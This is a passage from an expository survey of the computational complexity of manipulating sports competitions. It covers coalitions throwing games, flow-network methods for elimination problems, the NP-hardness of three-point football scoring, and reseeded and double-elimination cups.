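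The possible combinations of results in these open games correspond one-to-one with plans, so Russell and Walsh could use a known method for the elimination problem to decide whether a coalition can succeed. They only had to add a way of counting the throws. Fans working out whether a team is eliminated don't need this count, because no result in an unplayed game is a reversal.

Whether a team can still finish first depends on the games between its rivals as well as its own. Wayne (2001) gives a four-team example in *A New Property and a Faster Algorithm for Baseball Elimination*. Atlanta has 83 wins, Philadelphia 79, New York 78 and Montreal 76. Montreal has five games left and can reach only 81 wins, so it is out. Philadelphia has four left and could reach 83, but it is also out because Atlanta and New York still have six games against each other. If Atlanta wins any of them, it will have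 at least 84 wins. If it loses all six, New York will have at least 84.

Baumeister and Hogrebe (2022), in *On the Average-Case Complexity of Predicting Round-Robin Tournaments*, trace the computational study of such questions to a 1966 paper by Schwartz, who showed how to decide whether a team is out of contention for first place by calculating a flow through a network. According to Wayne, Alan Hoffman popularised the problem in the same decade. Hoffman and Rivlin then found that whenever a team is out, this can be proved simply by identifying a group of rivals whose average number of wins must end up higher than the team's best possible total. In the baseball example, the group is Atlanta and New York. They have 161 wins between them and will share six more from their own games, so they will average at least 83.5 wins, while Philadelphia can reach only 83.

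The same proof works for coalitions. The total for a group of rivals is their wins in games the coalition cannot alter plus the number of alterable games they play against one another. If that total divided by the number of rivals is more than the chosen team could win with every possible throw in its favour, no plan can work. Organisers could use this to show that a suspected coalition could not have fixed the title.

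### Losing to the chosen team first

The simplest way for a coalition member to help the chosen team is to lose to it. This brings the chosen team two wins closer to that member and one win closer to every other rival. Throwing a game to any other team lowers only one rival and raises another.

Russell and Walsh start with throws to the chosen team. An exchange argument shows that this never increases the number of throws needed. Suppose a plan works, but coalition member x beats the chosen team when it could have lost, and y throws a game to another team, z. If y instead plays that game honestly and x loses to the chosen team, the number of throws stays the same. The chosen team gains one win, and only y can have gained a win, at most one, so no team is ahead of the chosen team and the new plan also works.

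A coalition can repeat this exchange until every throw is to the chosen team or no more throws to that team are available. The chosen team never needs to throw a game.

The procedure has coalition members throw their games against the chosen team one at a time, starting with the member that has the most wins, and stops as soon as no rival is ahead. Suppose the chosen team has five wins, no outsider has more than six, and two members that would beat it have seven and four. If the member with seven wins throws its game, it and the chosen team both finish with six, so one throw is enough. If the member with four wins throws instead, the other still has seven and the coalition needs a second throw.

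If a rival is still ahead after the coalition has used every such throw, the chosen team's final score c is fixed at its number of wins in fair play plus the number of coalition members that would have beaten it. The coalition must then bring the remaining rivals down to c wins by throwing games that do not involve the chosen team.

This second stage is unnecessary if every team belongs to the coalition, because the chosen team could then win all its games. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019) study this case, in which any result can be reversed, in *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*. They prove that in a league of m teams, m − 2 reversals are always enough to make a team finish first or level for first. A league of 20 teams needs all 18 reversals if the chosen team would lose every game and one rival would win every game. Reversing the game between those two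 teams cuts the rival's lead from 19 wins to 17, and each further throw cuts it by one.

### Building the network

With a smaller coalition, the second stage may be necessary. It uses a flow network, a set of points called nodes joined by one-way arcs. Units of flow travel from a node called the source to one called the sink. Each arc has a capacity, which is the most flow it can carry, and a cost per unit of flow. All flow that enters any other node must also leave it.

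Here each unit of flow represents the win from one alterable game. The chosen team's own games are settled, so the network covers only the games between its rivals:

1. An arc with capacity 1 runs from the source to a node for each game that the coalition can still alter.
2. Two arcs run from each game node, one to each of the teams playing. The unit goes to the team that wins.
3. An arc runs from each team to the sink. Its capacity is c minus the team's fixed wins, meaning its wins in all games outside the network, including any against the chosen team.
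4. The arc from a game to the team that would lose it in fair play costs 1 per unit. All other arcs cost nothing.

The coalition then looks for a way to send one unit through every game node to the sink while reversing as few results as possible. Each reversed result is a thrown game. The capacities in the third step ensure that no rival finishes with more than c wins. If the network cannot carry a unit for every game, or if some rival already has more than c fixed wins, the coalition cannot make the chosen team win.

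Schwartz's original network, as Wayne describes it, has the same layout without the costs. It has one node for each pair of teams that still have games to play against each other, and the capacity of the arc into that node is the number of those games. For throws, it is easier to give each game its own node, because in a double round robin a member might be due to win at home and lose away, and then only the home game can be altered.

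*The New FIFA Rules Are Hard* (Kern and Paulusma, 1999) sets the teams' capacities in the same way, but shows that such a network no longer represents the results correctly when a win is worth three points and a draw one.

### Why the flow never splits a win

Every capacity here is a whole number, so at least one minimum-cost flow consists of whole units. This matters because a flow can also send half a unit from a game to each of the two teams, which would make no sense in a competition without draws.

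To see why, suppose an optimal flow splits some wins. If a game sends a fraction of a win to a team, then either another game also sends that team a fraction, or the team sends a fractional total to the sink. If one team sends a fractional total to the sink, another must too, because the overall total is a whole number. Following the arcs that carry fractions, ignoring their directions, therefore always leads to a closed loop.

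A little flow can move around this loop in either direction, because no arc on it is empty or full. If moving it one way raises the cost, moving it the other way lowers the cost by the same amount, so at least one direction doesn't raise the cost. The flow can keep moving in that direction until some arc on the loop carries a whole number of units. Each such step removes at least one fraction and creates none, so in the end the win in each game goes entirely to one team.

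Finding a minimum-cost flow takes polynomial time. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) relies on this for a similar problem in elections and notes that the known methods can return a flow in whole units. One method sends one unit at a time along the minimum-cost route available, and adding a unit may reroute an earlier one. With k alterable games, the method sends k units, and each requires a standard calculation of the minimum-cost route.

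The networks are also small. In a league of 20 teams, the chosen team has 19 rivals, which play 171 games against one another, so the network has at most 192 nodes and 532 arcs.

### A five-team example

Russell and Walsh illustrate the method with five teams, v0 to v4. Teams v0 and v3 form a coalition that wants v0 to win. The last column shows how many more wins each rival can take once v0's own games are settled.

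| Team | Beats in fair play | Wins in fair play | Fixed wins | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | v1, v3 | 2 | 2 | – |
| v1 | v2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v2 | v0, v4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| v3 | v1, v2, v4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| v4 | v0, v1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In fair play, v3 would finish first with three wins. The coalition cannot add to v0's total because v3 already loses to v0 and the two teams that beat v0 are not members, so c is 2.

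The network has three game nodes, for v3's games against v1, v2 and v4. Neither v2 nor v4 has room for another win, so v3 must beat both of them. That uses up its capacity of two, so it must lose to v1. This reverses one result, so the cost is 1. All five teams then finish with two wins, and v0 shares first place.

Russell and Walsh mistakenly write that the coalition can succeed by "switching any of the arcs where team v3 wins". If v3 loses to v2 or v4, that team finishes with three wins and v0 remains behind. Their method still gives the right answer, because the arcs from v2 and v4 to the sink have capacity 0.

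### When one throw requires another

In this example, v3 could lose directly to a team that had room for another win. Sometimes no such team is available. Suppose seven teams play a round robin, and Q and R want P to win.

| Team | Beats in fair play | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q, R, S | 3 |
| Q | R, T, U, V | 4 |
| R | S, T, U | 3 |
| S | Q, T | 2 |
| T | P, U, V | 3 |
| U | P, S, V | 3 |
| V | P, R, S | 3 |

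P already beats both members of the coalition, so c is 3. Q has one win too many and must throw a game. But the teams it beats, T, U and V, already have three wins each. If Q loses to one of them, that team finishes with four wins, and it will not throw any games because it is not in the coalition.

If Q loses to R, R rises to four wins, but R can then lose to S, which has room for one more win. All seven teams finish with three wins. This plan takes two throws, and no single throw works.

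In a cup, a plan with the fewest throws never has a team win a thrown game and then throw its next one, but in a round robin, passing on a win like this may be the only way to succeed. A coalition that considered each throw separately would miss this plan, because Q's loss to R on its own only replaces one leader with another. The flow calculation finds the plan because it includes all the capacities at once.

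*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* uses a network without nodes for games, which makes such chains easier to see. Each candidate starts with its original wins, and a win that moves from one candidate to another represents a reversed result. For the seven teams, one win would move from Q to R and another from R to S.

### Shared first place

Both examples end with every team tied, which Russell and Walsh count as success. A league that awards a single title would need a tie-break. If it drew lots, v0 would have a one in five chance of the title and P a one in seven chance.

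If the coalition wants an outright win, every rival must finish with at most c − 1 wins, so each capacity in the network falls by one. The exchange argument still holds, because the chosen team gains a win whenever another team does. But an outright win may be impossible. In the five-team example, v0 can have at most two wins, so the other four teams could have only one each. That allows six wins in total, but the ten games produce ten.

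Russell gives a six-team example in which the coalition wants t6 to finish first alone. In fair play, t1 and t6 both finish with four wins. If t5 is the coalition's only member, it can lose to t6, which then has five wins. If t1 is the only member, it already loses to t6, but it can also lose to t2, t3 or t4 and finish with three wins. Losing to t5 would not work, because t5 would then have four wins and share first place with t6.

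### Which teams could win, and which could qualify

The coalition may want to know every team it could make champion before it chooses one. Wayne proved that finding them all takes no longer than a single flow calculation. A team's best possible total is its current wins plus its remaining games. Wayne showed that a team is out exactly when this total is below a threshold that is the same for the whole league. Two teams with the same best possible total are therefore either both still in contention or both out, whoever their remaining opponents are.

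A team's best possible total with a given coalition is its wins in unalterable games plus the number of its alterable games. In the five-team example, this total is two for v0, four for v3 and three for each of the others. The threshold is two, so the coalition could give any of the five at least a share of first place, as the five-way tie confirms. The threshold doesn't show how many throws each team would need.

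Often the aim is to qualify for the next stage rather than to finish first. Russell and Walsh say that planning for a playoff place is NP-hard under most playoff systems. Wayne credits McCormick with proving that deciding whether a team can still finish in a given place or better is NP-complete. In that result, the number of places can grow with the size of the league.

In a single league scored by wins, the problem is still manageable if the number of places is small and fixed. To decide whether a team can finish in the bottom three, Kern and Paulusma try each pair of teams that could join it there and solve an ordinary elimination problem for each pair. Similarly, to get a team into the top four of a 20-team league, a coalition can try each set of three rivals that may finish above it, remove the limits on those rivals' wins, and run the flow calculation. A computer can easily check all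 969 sets. Russell's statement that more than two playoff places make the problem NP-hard is therefore too broad for a plain league, unless P equals NP.

### Throws with different prices

The rule of losing to the chosen team first depends on every throw costing the same. If x charges 10 to lose to the chosen team and y charges 1 to lose to z, replacing y's throw with x's adds 9 to the total cost. When costs differ, the coalition can no longer settle c in advance.

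The method can instead try every possible win total c for the chosen team and keep the cheapest plan, using each throw's price instead of a cost of 1. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* does this for microbribery in elections. The network now includes the chosen team's games, and no team can finish with more than c wins. Each rival's win carries a very large extra cost, so the minimum-cost flow gives the chosen team as many wins as possible, up to c. The method discards any value of c that the team fails to reach.

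In a 20-team league, teams average 9.5 wins, so a team needs at least 10 to finish first. That leaves only ten win totals to try, from 10 to 19, with one flow calculation for each.

Prices can also represent who is in the coalition. Brill and colleagues point out that Russell and Walsh's problem is a special case of theirs in which the results that nobody will change have very high prices. If the cheapest plan changes one of those results, the coalition has no plan that uses only its own members.

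### Stopping a team from winning

To stop a team from winning a round robin, a coalition only has to put one rival strictly ahead of it. If a thrown game lifts a third team even higher, the target still doesn't win. The coalition can therefore ignore the side effects that make the constructive problem hard to solve by hand, and it doesn't need a flow network.

If the target is outside the coalition, the coalition cannot reduce the target's score. Suppose the target has s wins in fair play and a rival has r. To finish ahead of the target, the rival needs s − r + 1 more wins, which can come only from coalition members that would otherwise beat it. If there are enough such members, the coalition needs to throw s − r + 1 games. It calculates this number for each rival and picks the rival that needs the fewest.

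In the five-team example, suppose v2 and v4 want to stop v3, which has three wins. Team v0 has two, so it needs two more to get ahead, as one more would only draw it level. Both v2 and v4 would beat v0 in fair play. If they both throw their games against it, v0 finishes with four wins.

A target that belongs to the coalition can also lose its own games. A loss to the rival narrows the gap between them by two wins, and a loss to anyone else narrows it by one. In the example, v3 can give up first place with a single loss to v2, which then leads with three wins to v3's two.

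Brill and colleagues prove that in a round robin of m teams, all willing to throw games, m/2 throws, rounded down, are always enough to stop a chosen target team from winning. For 20 teams, that is ten. Of the target's 19 rivals, the one with the most wins against the other 18 beats at least nine of them. If the target and the remaining rivals, at most nine, all lose to this team, it wins all 19 of its games with at most ten throws.

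Outsiders can be much harder to stop. *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments*, by Aziz, Brill and colleagues, calls a team a necessary winner if it wins however the undecided games turn out. An outsider is a necessary winner if no rival can pass its total even when every member that would beat that rival throws the game. An outsider that would win all its games always meets this condition, because it has m − 1 wins and each rival, having lost to it, can have at most m − 2.

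## Why three points for a win makes the problem hard

The flow network for a round robin relies on every game producing exactly one win, which goes to one of the two teams. Chess fits this pattern if one counts in half-points, because the two players always share two half-points. Football also fitted it when a win was worth two points and a draw one. A win is now worth three points, so a match with a winner adds three points to the table and a draw adds only two. This makes the elimination problem NP-complete.

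### Which scoring systems are easy

Kern and Paulusma classified every competition in which a loss is worth α points, a draw β and a win γ, with α ≤ β ≤ γ. They proved that the elimination problem takes polynomial time in three cases and is NP-complete in all others:

- α = β, so a draw is worth no more than a loss.
- β = γ, so a draw is worth as much as a win.
- α + γ = 2β, so a draw is worth exactly halfway between a loss and a win.

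*The computational complexity of the elimination problem in generalized sports competitions* (Kern and Paulusma, 2004) extended the classification to any number of possible results, including systems that score home and away teams differently. As Russell and Walsh state it, the elimination problem is polynomial if the normalised scoring model is {(i, n − i) : 0 ≤ i ≤ n}, and NP-complete otherwise. Each pair gives the two teams' points, so in an easy system the teams share a fixed total of n points and can split it in any whole-number way.

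Normalising a scoring model removes features that don't affect the answer:

- If a team gets some points whatever the result, one can credit them in advance. A league that gave three points for a win, two for a draw and one for a loss would be equivalent to old football, and therefore easy.
- One can multiply or divide all the points by the same number. Doubling turns chess scores into whole numbers.
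- One can delete any result that gives both teams at least as many points as some other result does. The rivals have to stay at or below the chosen team's total, so the lower-scoring result is always at least as good.

Ice hockey shows the effect of the last step. In the National Hockey League, a win is worth two points and an overtime loss is worth one. A 2-1 split gives the loser a point it would not get from a 2-0 split, so one can delete the 2-1 split. Only 2-0 and 0-2 remain, and dividing the points by two gives win-loss scoring.

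| Scoring system | Possible points | After normalising | Elimination problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-loss | 1-0, 0-1 | 1-0, 0-1 | Polynomial |
| Chess | 1-0, ½-½, 0-1 | 2-0, 1-1, 0-2 | Polynomial |
| Old football | 2-0, 1-1, 0-2 | 2-0, 1-1, 0-2 | Polynomial |
| Volleyball | 3-0, 2-1, 1-2, 0-3 | 3-0, 2-1, 1-2, 0-3 | Polynomial |
| Ice hockey | 2-0, 2-1, 1-2, 0-2 | 1-0, 0-1 | Polynomial |
| Modern football | 3-0, 1-1, 0-3 | 3-0, 1-1, 0-3 | NP-complete |

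The scoring systems that make the problem easy all reduce to win-loss games. In *Football Elimination is Hard to Decide Under the 3–Point–Rule*, Bernholt, Gülich and colleagues treat a match under the old football rule as two win-loss games between the same teams, with a draw when each team wins one. A volleyball match, where a five-set win brings two points instead of three and gives the loser one, is equivalent to three win-loss games. The only change to the network is a larger capacity for each match.

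Three points for a win makes the problem hard because a draw is worth only one point, which is less than half a win. If a draw were worth one and a half points, every team's total would be 1.5 times what it was under the old rule of two points for a win and one for a draw, and the problem would be the same as before.

### Where the flow goes wrong

Suppose rivals X and Y have one game left, against each other. X can take two more points without overtaking the chosen team, and Y can take none. If a win is worth two points, X can win without overtaking the chosen team. If a win is worth three, a win takes X past the chosen team, and a draw takes Y past it. The chosen team will be overtaken, even though a draw adds only two points in total and the rivals have room for two between them.

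A flow network would not capture this. To allow for draws, it has to let either two or three points pass through each game, but it can then send two points to X and none to Y. Kern and Paulusma point out that one could repair the network with a "capacity gap", a rule that an arc may carry either at most one unit or exactly three. The repaired network describes football correctly, so their hardness result also proves that finding flows with such gaps is NP-complete.

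### A logic problem in the form of a league table

Bernholt and colleagues first credit both teams with a draw in every remaining game, so a win adds two points to the winner's total and takes one from the loser's. They measure every total relative to that of the chosen team, which has finished its games. The chosen team can finish first or tied for first if the remaining games can leave every other team at zero or below.

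Under win-loss scoring, a team that must give up a win can pass it along a chain of other teams, as Q passed one to S through R in the seven-team example. Under the new football rule, the excess grows as it moves. A team one point over the limit must turn a draw into a loss, which gives its opponent two more points. If that opponent was already at the limit, it must turn two draws into losses, and each of its opponents in those games gains two points. Bernholt and colleagues call this an avalanche effect.

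They use it to encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic. The input is a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is true, or x₄ is false". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition. The league contains these teams:

1. Each variable has a team that is one point over the limit. It has two games left, against a left-hand and a right-hand opponent, and must lose at least one. A loss to the left means that the variable is false, and a loss to the right means that it is true.
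2. Below each of these two opponents is a branching tree of teams, all at the limit except those at the bottom, which have room for two points. A loss by the team at the top starts an avalanche that fills the bottom teams on that side. On the other side, every game can end in a draw, so the bottom teams keep their room.
3. Each condition has a team that is also one point over the limit. It has three games left, against bottom teams that represent its three alternatives. The avalanche has filled those that represent false alternatives, so the team can shed its point only if at least one alternative is true.

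The chosen team can therefore win the league exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. A fast method for deciding whether a team can win under three-point scoring would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Bernholt and colleagues then add dummy teams to show that the table could arise in a real season, which makes the league four times as large. Even the league for two conditions on four variables grows from 31 teams to 124.

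No team in this construction has more than three games left, so the problem is already hard with three rounds to go. It is easy when each team has at most two games left, because lines drawn between teams that still have to meet then form only separate paths and rings. A team at the end of a path has one game left. The best result for the chosen team is that this team wins if it can do so without overtaking the chosen team, draws if it has room only for a draw, and otherwise loses. We can then remove it, adjust its opponent's total and move on to the next team. For a ring, we try all three results of one game, each of which leaves a path.

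The number of teams in a game also matters. *This House Proves that Debating is Harder than Soccer* (Neumann and Wiese, 2016) shows that in debating leagues with four teams per debate, the problem is NP-hard even when no team has more than two debates left.

Three points for a win also spoils Wayne's shortcut of using a single threshold to find every team still in contention. According to Bernholt and colleagues, Gusfield and Martel proved that such a threshold also exists in football. But calculating it would solve the elimination problem, so no polynomial-time method can find it unless P equals NP.

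### From remaining games to thrown games

Russell and Walsh apply the same dividing line to coalitions. Two members can arrange any result when they play each other. A member playing an outsider can only give points away, so the member must get no more points than in fair play and the outsider must get no fewer. This rules out some of the results in the scoring model, so they have to check that the problem is still easy with the results that remain.

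A game between a coalition member and an outsider can be put in the easy form by crediting the outsider in advance with the points it would get in fair play. Suppose a volleyball team in the coalition would beat an outsider 2-1 on points. The outsider gets its one point whatever happens, and the other two can be split 2-0, 1-1 or 0-2 between the member and the outsider, which is the easy form with n = 2. In general, if the member would get c points in fair play, the two teams have c points left to share. In any easy system, a coalition can therefore find out in polynomial time whether it can succeed.

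Russell uses the result to answer three questions that Faliszewski and colleagues left open in their work on Copeland elections, but only for thrown games, not ballots. If a win is worth 1 point and a draw is worth 0, ½ or 1, the system is always easy. If a draw is worth 0, normalising leaves only the 0-0 result. If a draw is worth 1 point to each side, normalising removes the draw.

Finding the fewest games to throw is a separate problem. Russell and Walsh prove their result for win-loss scoring and conjecture that similar methods would work for other systems. Chess scoring already makes this difficult, because a player who should win can give away one half-point by drawing or two by losing, and either way has thrown one game. The first half-point should therefore have weight 1 and the second weight 0, but a minimum-cost flow would use the zero-weight one first. The network can still find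 the plan that gives away the fewest half-points, but that plan may throw more games than necessary.

### The missing half of the proof

Russell and Walsh also state that planning thrown games is NP-complete in all the other systems, including modern football. In their proof, they treat games the coalition can alter as unplayed and cite Kern and Paulusma. This makes the coalition's problem an elimination problem, so it cannot be harder than elimination in general. But the proof doesn't establish that the coalition's problem is hard, because coalitions might produce only easy cases.

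A hardness proof has to go in the other direction, starting from any elimination problem and building a coalition problem with the same answer. Russell's thesis instead repeats the mapping from thrown games to remaining games and concludes that "the problems are identical".

The other direction takes some work because the unplayed games in a league can form almost any pattern, whereas a coalition can alter every game between its members. Bernholt and colleagues need a sparse pattern, with at most three games left per team. Coalition members also have no guaranteed points against outsiders, since they can deliberately lose any game they would have won or drawn.

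A related question suggests that complete sets of games might be easier to handle than sparse ones. In *Deciding Soccer Scores and Partial Orientations of Graphs*, Pálvölgyi asks whether a given list of points totals is possible when a win is worth three points. This is NP-complete if the pattern of games played can be arbitrary. Pálvölgyi could not settle the question for a finished single round robin, in which everybody has played everybody, but conjectured that it takes polynomial time. Burcsi (2013) listed this case as an open problem in *Decision of Soccer Score Sequences*, a note last updated in October 2014.

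Russell and Walsh's claim is nevertheless probably true for football. If an outsider is already level with the chosen team's final total, even a draw would put it ahead, so a member due to beat it has to win. This would give members points that they cannot give away. Leaving very little total room for extra points could also force members to draw with each other, because a game with a winner adds one more point to the table than a draw does. A full proof would have to combine these devices with a known hard problem, and neither the paper nor the thesis contains such a proof.

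### Finishing in the top K

A team that only wants to qualify needs to finish in the top K places. Christensen, Knudsen and Larsen confirm in *Soccer Is Harder Than Football* ("football" means the American game) that under win-loss scoring, deciding whether a team can do this takes polynomial time for any constant K and is NP-complete only when K is part of the input.

*Beyond Round Robin* (Devriesere, Goossens and Spieksma, 2025) describes the problem as NP-complete for the top k places with k greater than one. Read literally, this would make the problem hard even for the top two places, which contradicts the result for constant K.

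Trying every set of K − 1 rivals that might finish above the team becomes impractical as K grows, because there are too many sets. The Champions League now has a single table of 36 clubs. The top eight go straight to the round of 16, and the top 24 stay in the competition. If it were scored by wins, checking whether a club could reach the top eight would take up to 6.7 million flow calculations, and checking whether it could reach the top 24 would take up to 834 million.

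With three points for a win, the problem is hard even for K = 1. It is no easier for larger K, because adding a team to the league that is far ahead of the rest turns a question about first place into one about second place.

Knocking a team out of the qualifying places is also harder than denying it the title. A coalition can deny a team the title by lifting one rival above it, but pushing the team out of the top K requires lifting K rivals, which may need points from the same games. Christensen and colleagues proved that, under the three-point rule, it is NP-hard to decide whether the remaining games could leave a team in last place. Their proof uses trees and avalanches like those of Bernholt and colleagues, but each team has to reach a minimum total instead of staying below a maximum.

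Goal difference adds another complication. Christensen and colleagues proved that, even when the winner of each remaining game is known, it is NP-complete to decide whether the winning margins can lift a team that has finished its games to a given place among teams level on points.

### How little the hardness protects

A World Cup group has four teams and six games. Each game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so the group has 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of results. The last two games have only nine. A computer can list all 729 immediately, and players or coaches can work through the nine by hand. Goal difference adds more cases, but the number of plausible scores is still small. NP-hardness describes how the work grows as competitions get larger, so it doesn't apply to a group fixed at four teams.

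With three rounds to go, a 20-team league has 30 games left, which can end in about 206 trillion ways, too many to list. Devriesere and colleagues report that people usually solve such problems with integer programming, a general technique for choosing whole-number values under constraints. Each remaining match has three variables, for a home win, a draw and an away win, and exactly one of them must equal 1. The program adds up the points and finds the smallest number of teams that can finish ahead of the team in question. If that number is at least k, the team is out of the top k. Football elimination is a common enough test for such software that the *Proceedings of the 2024 XCSP3 Competition* (2024) include it among the problems for constraint solvers.

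Russell tested a related method on ice hockey, calculating how many points each team needed to be sure of a playoff place under rules with several places, wild cards and tie-breaks. The 2006–07 season produced 5,430 such problems, one for each team on each game day. Russell estimates that plain enumeration would not have finished within five minutes on 5,075 of them. The final method, which combined enumeration, flows and a search that avoids checking equivalent cases twice, solved them all. A typical problem took a fraction of a second, and some results came five days before a national newspaper announced them.

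Small coalitions can avoid the hardness even more simply. Suppose three teams in a 20-team single round robin want an outsider to win under football scoring. They all lose to that team, which fixes its final total. They then go through the other 16 outsiders one at a time, trying the 27 combinations of results against the three members and discarding any that lift the outsider above the chosen team. Between outsiders, they only need to remember which combinations of points totals the three members could have reached so far. Each total is between 0 and 57, so there are fewer than 200,000 combinations, and the calculation takes at most about 84 million steps.

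Each extra member multiplies that limit by roughly 160, so the method would not work for a coalition of ten. But the running time is polynomial in the size of the league for any fixed number of members, and Russell expects real coalitions to be small.

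## Reseeding, second chances and uncertain results

The fast method for a fixed cup relies on a bracket that never changes, elimination after one defeat, and results the coalition knows in advance. If organisers reseed the cup or give teams a second chance, a small coalition can still check its plans one by one. Uncertain results make planning much harder, because a plan then has to work for many possible sets of survivors.

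### Reseeding after each round

Under ranked reseeding, organisers pair the remaining teams again before every round, matching the best with the worst. Any result can therefore change any pairing in the next round.

Suppose eight teams are ranked 1 to 8, and the higher-ranked team wins every game except that team 4 beats team 1. In fair play, the top four win their first games, team 4 beats team 1 in the semi-final, and team 2 wins the title. If team 2 throws its first game to team 7, reseeding pairs team 1 with team 7 and team 3 with team 4 in the semi-finals. Teams 1 and 3 win, and team 1 beats team 3 in the final. In a fixed bracket with the same first round, teams 1 and 4 would meet in the semi-final whatever team 2 did.

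The example also shows why the fixed-cup method fails here. That method finds the possible winners of each part of the bracket separately, but a reseeded cup has no separate parts. A coalition would have to keep track of sets of surviving teams, and each extra coalition member can double the number of sets.

Russell and Walsh show that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time for a coalition of fixed size c. At most c members play in any round, and each either throws its game or plays honestly, so a round offers at most 2^c combinations. A cup with m teams has log₂ m rounds, which gives at most (2^c)^(log₂ m) = m^c combinations over the whole cup. Simulating each one takes m − 1 games, so the coalition can try them all and keep the successful one with the fewest throws.

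The count of m^c plans is an overestimate, because each member can throw only one game. Each member chooses one of log₂ m rounds or none, so there are at most (1 + log₂ m)^c plans. For five members among 128 players, that is 32,768 plans, whereas m^c is about 34 billion. Reseeding therefore gives little protection against a few conspirators.

### Second chances

In a double-elimination cup, teams start in a winners' bracket, drop into a losers' bracket after their first defeat, and go out after their second. The winners of the two brackets meet in the final. Stanton and Williams (2013) use the term "link function" for the rule that assigns each loser a place in the losers' bracket. In *The structure, efficacy, and manipulation of double-elimination tournaments*, they found that organisers have no standard link function and that the ones they use fall short of several design goals.

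Williams, in *Knockout Tournaments*, notes that double elimination, unlike a plain cup, can give a player acting alone a reason to lose on purpose. An eight-team example shows how a team can gain. In the first round A plays B, C plays D, E plays F and G plays H. The winners of the first two games meet in one semi-final, and the winners of the other two meet in the other. In fair play:

- A beats everybody except C.
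- C beats everybody except B and F.
- E beats B, F and G.
- F and G both beat H.

If everybody plays honestly, C beats A in the semi-final and then wins the winners' bracket. A wins all its games in the losers' bracket but loses to C again in the final.

Now suppose A throws its first game to B. B then beats C in the semi-final, and C drops into the losers' bracket, where F eliminates it. A beats D, G, F and B in the losers' bracket and then E in the final, without ever playing C, the one team it cannot beat.

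The trick depends on the link function, which here sends the loser of each semi-final into the opposite half of the losers' bracket. If C had stayed in its own half, it would have met A there and knocked it out. Organisers have good reason to cross the halves, because it reduces rematches. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, in *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments*, list avoiding rematches among Stanton and Williams's design goals, along with a balanced losers' bracket and games between teams that lost at about the same stage.

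Stanton and Williams showed that coalitions can also exploit the format, with members throwing matches to improve their chance of winning. For a coalition of fixed size c, Russell and Walsh use the same kind of counting argument as for reseeding. They allow 2^c combinations at each of log₂ m levels, for a total of m^c again.

That is too few levels, because the losers' bracket has more rounds than the winners' bracket. According to Fandom's *Double elimination tournament*, an eight-team event has four losers' rounds. The first-round losers play one another, the survivors play the losing semi-finalists, the two teams left then meet, and the winner plays the loser of the winners' final. The winners' bracket adds three rounds. The final can add two more games, because the unbeaten team usually gets a second game if it loses the first.

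A cup with m = 2^k teams has k winners' rounds, 2(k − 1) losers' stages and up to two final games, for a total of at most 3k stages. The corrected bound is (2^c)^(3k) = m^(3c), which is still polynomial for a fixed c, so the theorem holds. Again, far fewer plans need to be checked, because each member can throw at most two games. With 128 players, each member has at most 232 ways to choose when to lose, so two members have fewer than 54,000 combinations.

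### Playing fair or losing outright

Suppose the bracket is fixed again and one defeat means elimination, but the coalition knows only the probability of each result. A member could now play slightly below its best instead of losing outright. Chaudhary and colleagues show that it never needs to. Let p be the member's chance of winning its current game, W the chosen team's chance of the title if the member wins, and L its chance if the member loses. The chosen team's overall chance is

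pW + (1 − p)L

If L is greater than W, every reduction in p helps, so the member should reduce it to zero. Otherwise no reduction helps, and the member should play fair. For example, suppose W is 50 per cent, L is 70 per cent and the member would normally win 60 per cent of the time. The chosen team has a 58 per cent chance if the member plays fair. That rises to 64 per cent if the member halves its own chance of winning, and to 70 per cent if the member is sure to lose.

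The difficulty is that W and L depend on what other members do and on which teams get through elsewhere. Mattei and colleagues studied coalitions that must decide before the first game which games to throw, perhaps because nobody can reach the players once the competition has begun. They found a polynomial-time method for one format, the challenge tournament, in which the winner of each game stays on to play the next entrant in a set order.

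In a challenge tournament, a coalition can plan backwards from the last game. The next challenger is always known, so once the coalition has decided what its members should do in later games, it can compare the two or three options for the current one. In a cup, the next opponent comes from another part of the bracket, where other members may also be throwing games, so the best plan for each part can depend on the plan for the other. Mattei and colleagues proved that the cup problem is in NP, meaning that a proposed plan is quick to check. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the 2015 journal version of this work left open whether the problem is NP-hard.

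### Changing the plan between rounds

A coalition that can communicate during the cup doesn't have to fix its throws in advance. Suppose q, a member, is due to play x in the second round of a 16-team cup, and q would win. The winner will then play either y or z, who meet in the first round with even chances. Whichever of them gets through is certain to win its second game too. The other relevant results are certain:

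- x beats y but loses to z.
- q beats z but loses to y.
- The chosen team is sure to reach the final, where it would beat q or x but lose to y or z.

If y wins its first game, q should lose to x, which will then eliminate y. If z wins, q should beat x and eliminate z itself. By waiting for the first-round result, the coalition guarantees the chosen team the title. If q had to decide before the cup began, the chosen team's chance would be 50 per cent whether q decided to win or lose.

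Chaudhary and colleagues call such a plan adaptive. They proved that the coalition's problem is hard whether the coalition decides in advance which matches to throw or adapts its plan, and that the adaptive version is harder in theory.

### Letting one player choose the winner

The proofs use a four-player section of the bracket where a coalition member q cannot win but can decide who does. In the first round, q plays t, and f plays a weak player d. In fair play, q beats t, t beats f, and f beats both d and q. If q plays honestly, it knocks out t and then loses to f, who wins the section. If q throws its first game, t goes through and beats f. q's choice sets the value of one variable in a logic problem, with t standing for true and f for false.

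A larger piece with eight players offers a choice of three winners. In successive rounds, q could meet c₁, c₂ and c₃. It can beat the first two but loses to c₃. Among these three, c₁ beats both the others and c₂ beats c₃, so whoever eliminates q wins the piece. Each such piece represents one condition in a 3-SAT problem, the logic problem behind the football result. By choosing the winner, q marks one of the condition's three alternatives as true.

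The rest of the cup tests whether these choices are consistent:

1. The winners of the variable pieces play one another with even chances until one reaches the semi-final. The winners of the condition pieces do the same, and the two survivors meet there.
2. The condition's player wins the semi-final only if the variable's player contradicts it, for instance if the alternative requires a variable to be true and the other player stands for false.
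3. The chosen team is sure to reach the final from the other half. It beats every variable's player and loses to every condition's player.

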